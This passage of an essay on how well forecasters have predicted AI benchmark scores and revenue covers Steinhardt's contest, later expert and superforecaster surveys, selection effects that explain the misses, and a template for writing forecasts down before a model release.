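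Judging forecasts by percentiles alone also favours vague ones, since someone who spreads the probability evenly from 0% to 100% will seldom be very surprised. A scoring rule can correct for this, and a common one gives a penalty of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the range that contains the result. Someone who spreads the probability evenly over 20 ranges of five points each always gets a penalty of 4.3. The forecaster who extends the trend gives about 39% to the five points around 60%, so the penalty is only 1.3 for a result there but about 7.7 for a result around 75%.

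### Steinhardt's contest

The best-known test of AI forecasters began in August 2021, when the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt and his research group asked for forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a prize of $5,000 per question. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecast for 30 June 2022 was 12.7%, and the outcome was 50.3%. On MMLU, the forecast was 57.1% and the outcome 68%. Forecasters had given scores that high a very low probability on both benchmarks.

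Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which explains part of the miss. The forecaster Eli Lifland thought wider limits would have had perhaps a 40% chance of bringing the MMLU result inside his 90% range, but he was fairly sure the MATH result would still have fallen outside. Steinhardt had also paid another group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast without such limits. Its forecasters gave only about a 25% chance of MATH scores above 50.3% by 2026, four years later.

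The forecasters were also unlucky with the date, because Google's 50.3% on MATH came out on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the best score would have been around 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic, though they would still have been badly wrong about the following week. This is a reason to score forecasts at several dates.

Forecasts for the second year were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for the June 2023 results. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters again missed MMLU badly.

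He also compared forecasts of 2024 MMLU scores by AI experts and by superforecasters, people with a strong record of forecasting all kinds of events. A year before the answer was due, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that the score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. Both figures would have been about 5% if the two groups had judged their uncertainty well and the Metaculus forecasters had agreed with them. The experts had the advantage on this question, but both groups had given too little probability to a very high score.

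### Recent forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

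That looks like four or five years of progress at once, but the score is very rough. The benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2's result comes from the set for the third quarter of 2025. A reader commented that this set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best four models before it had solved one each. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but it's hard to say by how much.

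In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR's record reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May, already above the public's forecast and 18 minutes short of the experts', with seven months left.

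Those forecasts were below the existing trend. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR's horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, a horizon of 1.5 hours at the end of April would grow to five or six hours by the end of December. A model could therefore comfortably beat the panel's forecasts without representing a capability jump.

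A larger survey gave a more even result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 people with what happened by the end of 2025. The table gives both the earlier best score and o3's score where OpenAI's o3 raised the best score after the survey's first figures.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
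| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
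| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters greatly underestimated revenue and hacking, and overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held down the SWE-bench scores, but it wrote this before OpenAI's audit, so faulty questions may explain more of the overestimate than it thought. The FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than it was, because it was judged against results on the uncorrected problems.

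These people were mostly readers of a newsletter about AI, and half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines later than 2030 did about as well on the questions as those who expected them sooner, so expecting fast progress probably doesn't explain why the group did well.

A forecast above the trend can still be too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year, while the long-run trend implied a little under 20. Within weeks she thought this was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Her forecast of general ability, made at the same time, may turn out to be about right. She predicted 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Epoch AI's score for GPT-6 Astra in September was 167.

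### Forecasters who expected too much

Other forecasters have moved their dates later. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029. After GPT-5, he lowered this to about 15%.

The scenario *AI 2027* also set one of its starting points too high. Its estimate of how much AI tools were speeding up work in early 2025 predated a METR study in which the tools slowed programmers down. Reviewing the scenario, AI Futures Project said that the speed-up it had assumed for early 2025 seemed to have arrived only late that year. Progress in coding then went faster than the group expected, and in early 2026 it moved its forecast dates earlier again. By August, those dates had moved only slightly earlier still, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

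The median forecast on Metaculus for when the first "weakly general" AI will appear has also moved later at times, and in July 2026 it was August 2028. The question requires one system to pass several unrelated tests, so a single test can move the date later even while models improve at everything else. A changed date is also weaker evidence than a resolved forecast, because the new date may be the wrong one.

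The broader Metaculus record once supported the same conclusion. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. In a discussion of *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, one commenter argued that the misses on MATH and MMLU were more relevant than a typical Metaculus question, but didn't strongly outweigh that finding. That argument was fair at the time but is weaker now, because all 64 questions closed before the large improvements of 2022 and later.

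### Do experts underestimate AI in general?

Most of the famous misses involve benchmarks that researchers chose because models were bad at them. When the best score is 7%, it can rise by up to 93 points but can't fall, because later models that score lower don't change the record. Even well-judged forecasts will therefore miss by more when they are too low than when they are too high. As a result, the average size of the misses exaggerates any bias toward low forecasts, and counting how often results fall above the forecasters' medians is a better test.

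Developers also work hard on benchmarks that customers and journalists watch. A commenter on Steinhardt's first report pointed out that the best LAMBADA score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication. Forecasters could have used cases like this to estimate how quickly scores rise on a new benchmark. The fourth benchmark in Steinhardt's contest tested whether image programs could resist deliberately misleading pictures. The big language model developers put less effort into it, and progress was slower than forecast.

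The misses are also related. One better language model can raise scores on MATH, MMLU and a dozen other tests, so several misses in the same year may come from a single mistake about one model.

But selection can't explain all the forecasting errors. AI companies' revenue wasn't chosen for being hard to predict or achieve, yet forecasters who were unusually optimistic about AI still guessed only about half the true figure. Knowing that developers target a benchmark doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. Some people in the 2025 survey expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified for this reason, and the scores were lower than they expected.

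Forecasters have often underestimated progress on tests of language, mathematics and programming where scores started low and developers were trying to raise them. Their forecasts of AI's effects outside such tests have sometimes been too low and sometimes too high. The evidence therefore fits a bias limited to such tests better than a general one. To check whether the bias is general, researchers would need to draw questions at random from a long list of benchmarks and real-world measures, including obscure ones, and collect forecasts before anyone knew which would become popular.

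### What to write down before the next release

A research group can prepare for a release in an afternoon. Members should write their forecasts separately, so that the most confident person doesn't sway the others, and then combine them. They should send a dated copy to someone outside the group. Here is an invented entry for a benchmark of contract-review tasks.

| Item | What the group writes |
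|---|---|
| Measure | Version 2 of the benchmark, standard harness, highest effort setting, 5 million tokens per attempt; runs with cheating count as failures |
| Current position | Best score 52%, rising by 12 points a year |
| Forecast for a release in six months | 5th percentile 53%, median 59%, 95th percentile 69% |
| What would count as a jump | 70% or more, which is at least a year ahead of the trend |
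| What would make us withdraw that verdict | The model scores below 65% on 100 newly written tasks that are equally hard |
| What would make us expect slower progress | This release and the next both score below the trend |

The group has to choose the trend in advance, because the choice of baseline can change the verdict, as it did for o1-preview. It should also say how the forecast changes if the release is late. In this example, each extra month adds one point to the trend and to the score needed for a jump.

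The measure needs to be defined with the same care. After Steinhardt's 2023 forecasts closed, a reader asked why GPT-4 with a code interpreter, which reached 84.3% on MATH, shouldn't count. The rules excluded calculators because many of the problems become easy if you can try a thousand answers by computer. Without that rule, the two sides could have argued about the result indefinitely. Groups should also forecast some measures of useful work, not just training loss.

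Written predictions without numbers are better than none, but they are harder to score. Cotra predicted that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) recounts that she later decided this was clearly wrong, then found the case more ambiguous. In 2022 Gwern predicted that the biggest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct use of their models. He later marked this as his most important mistake, because ChatGPT's success made them rush to do so. He gave no probability, so readers can't tell how surprised he should have been.

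It also helps to record the reasons for a forecast, because a group that keeps only the number can't tell luck from a sound understanding of the trend. Steinhardt had listed the improvements he expected on MATH, and most of them happened. But he had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data, and that the next model to set the record might have less specialised training in mathematics than the last. His final number was good partly because some of his errors offset each other.

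Finally, the group should note what its members already know. One participant in Steinhardt's contest withdrew from the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public. An employee who has seen a model's early test results can make an excellent forecast, but that forecast is very little evidence of whether outsiders should have expected the same result.
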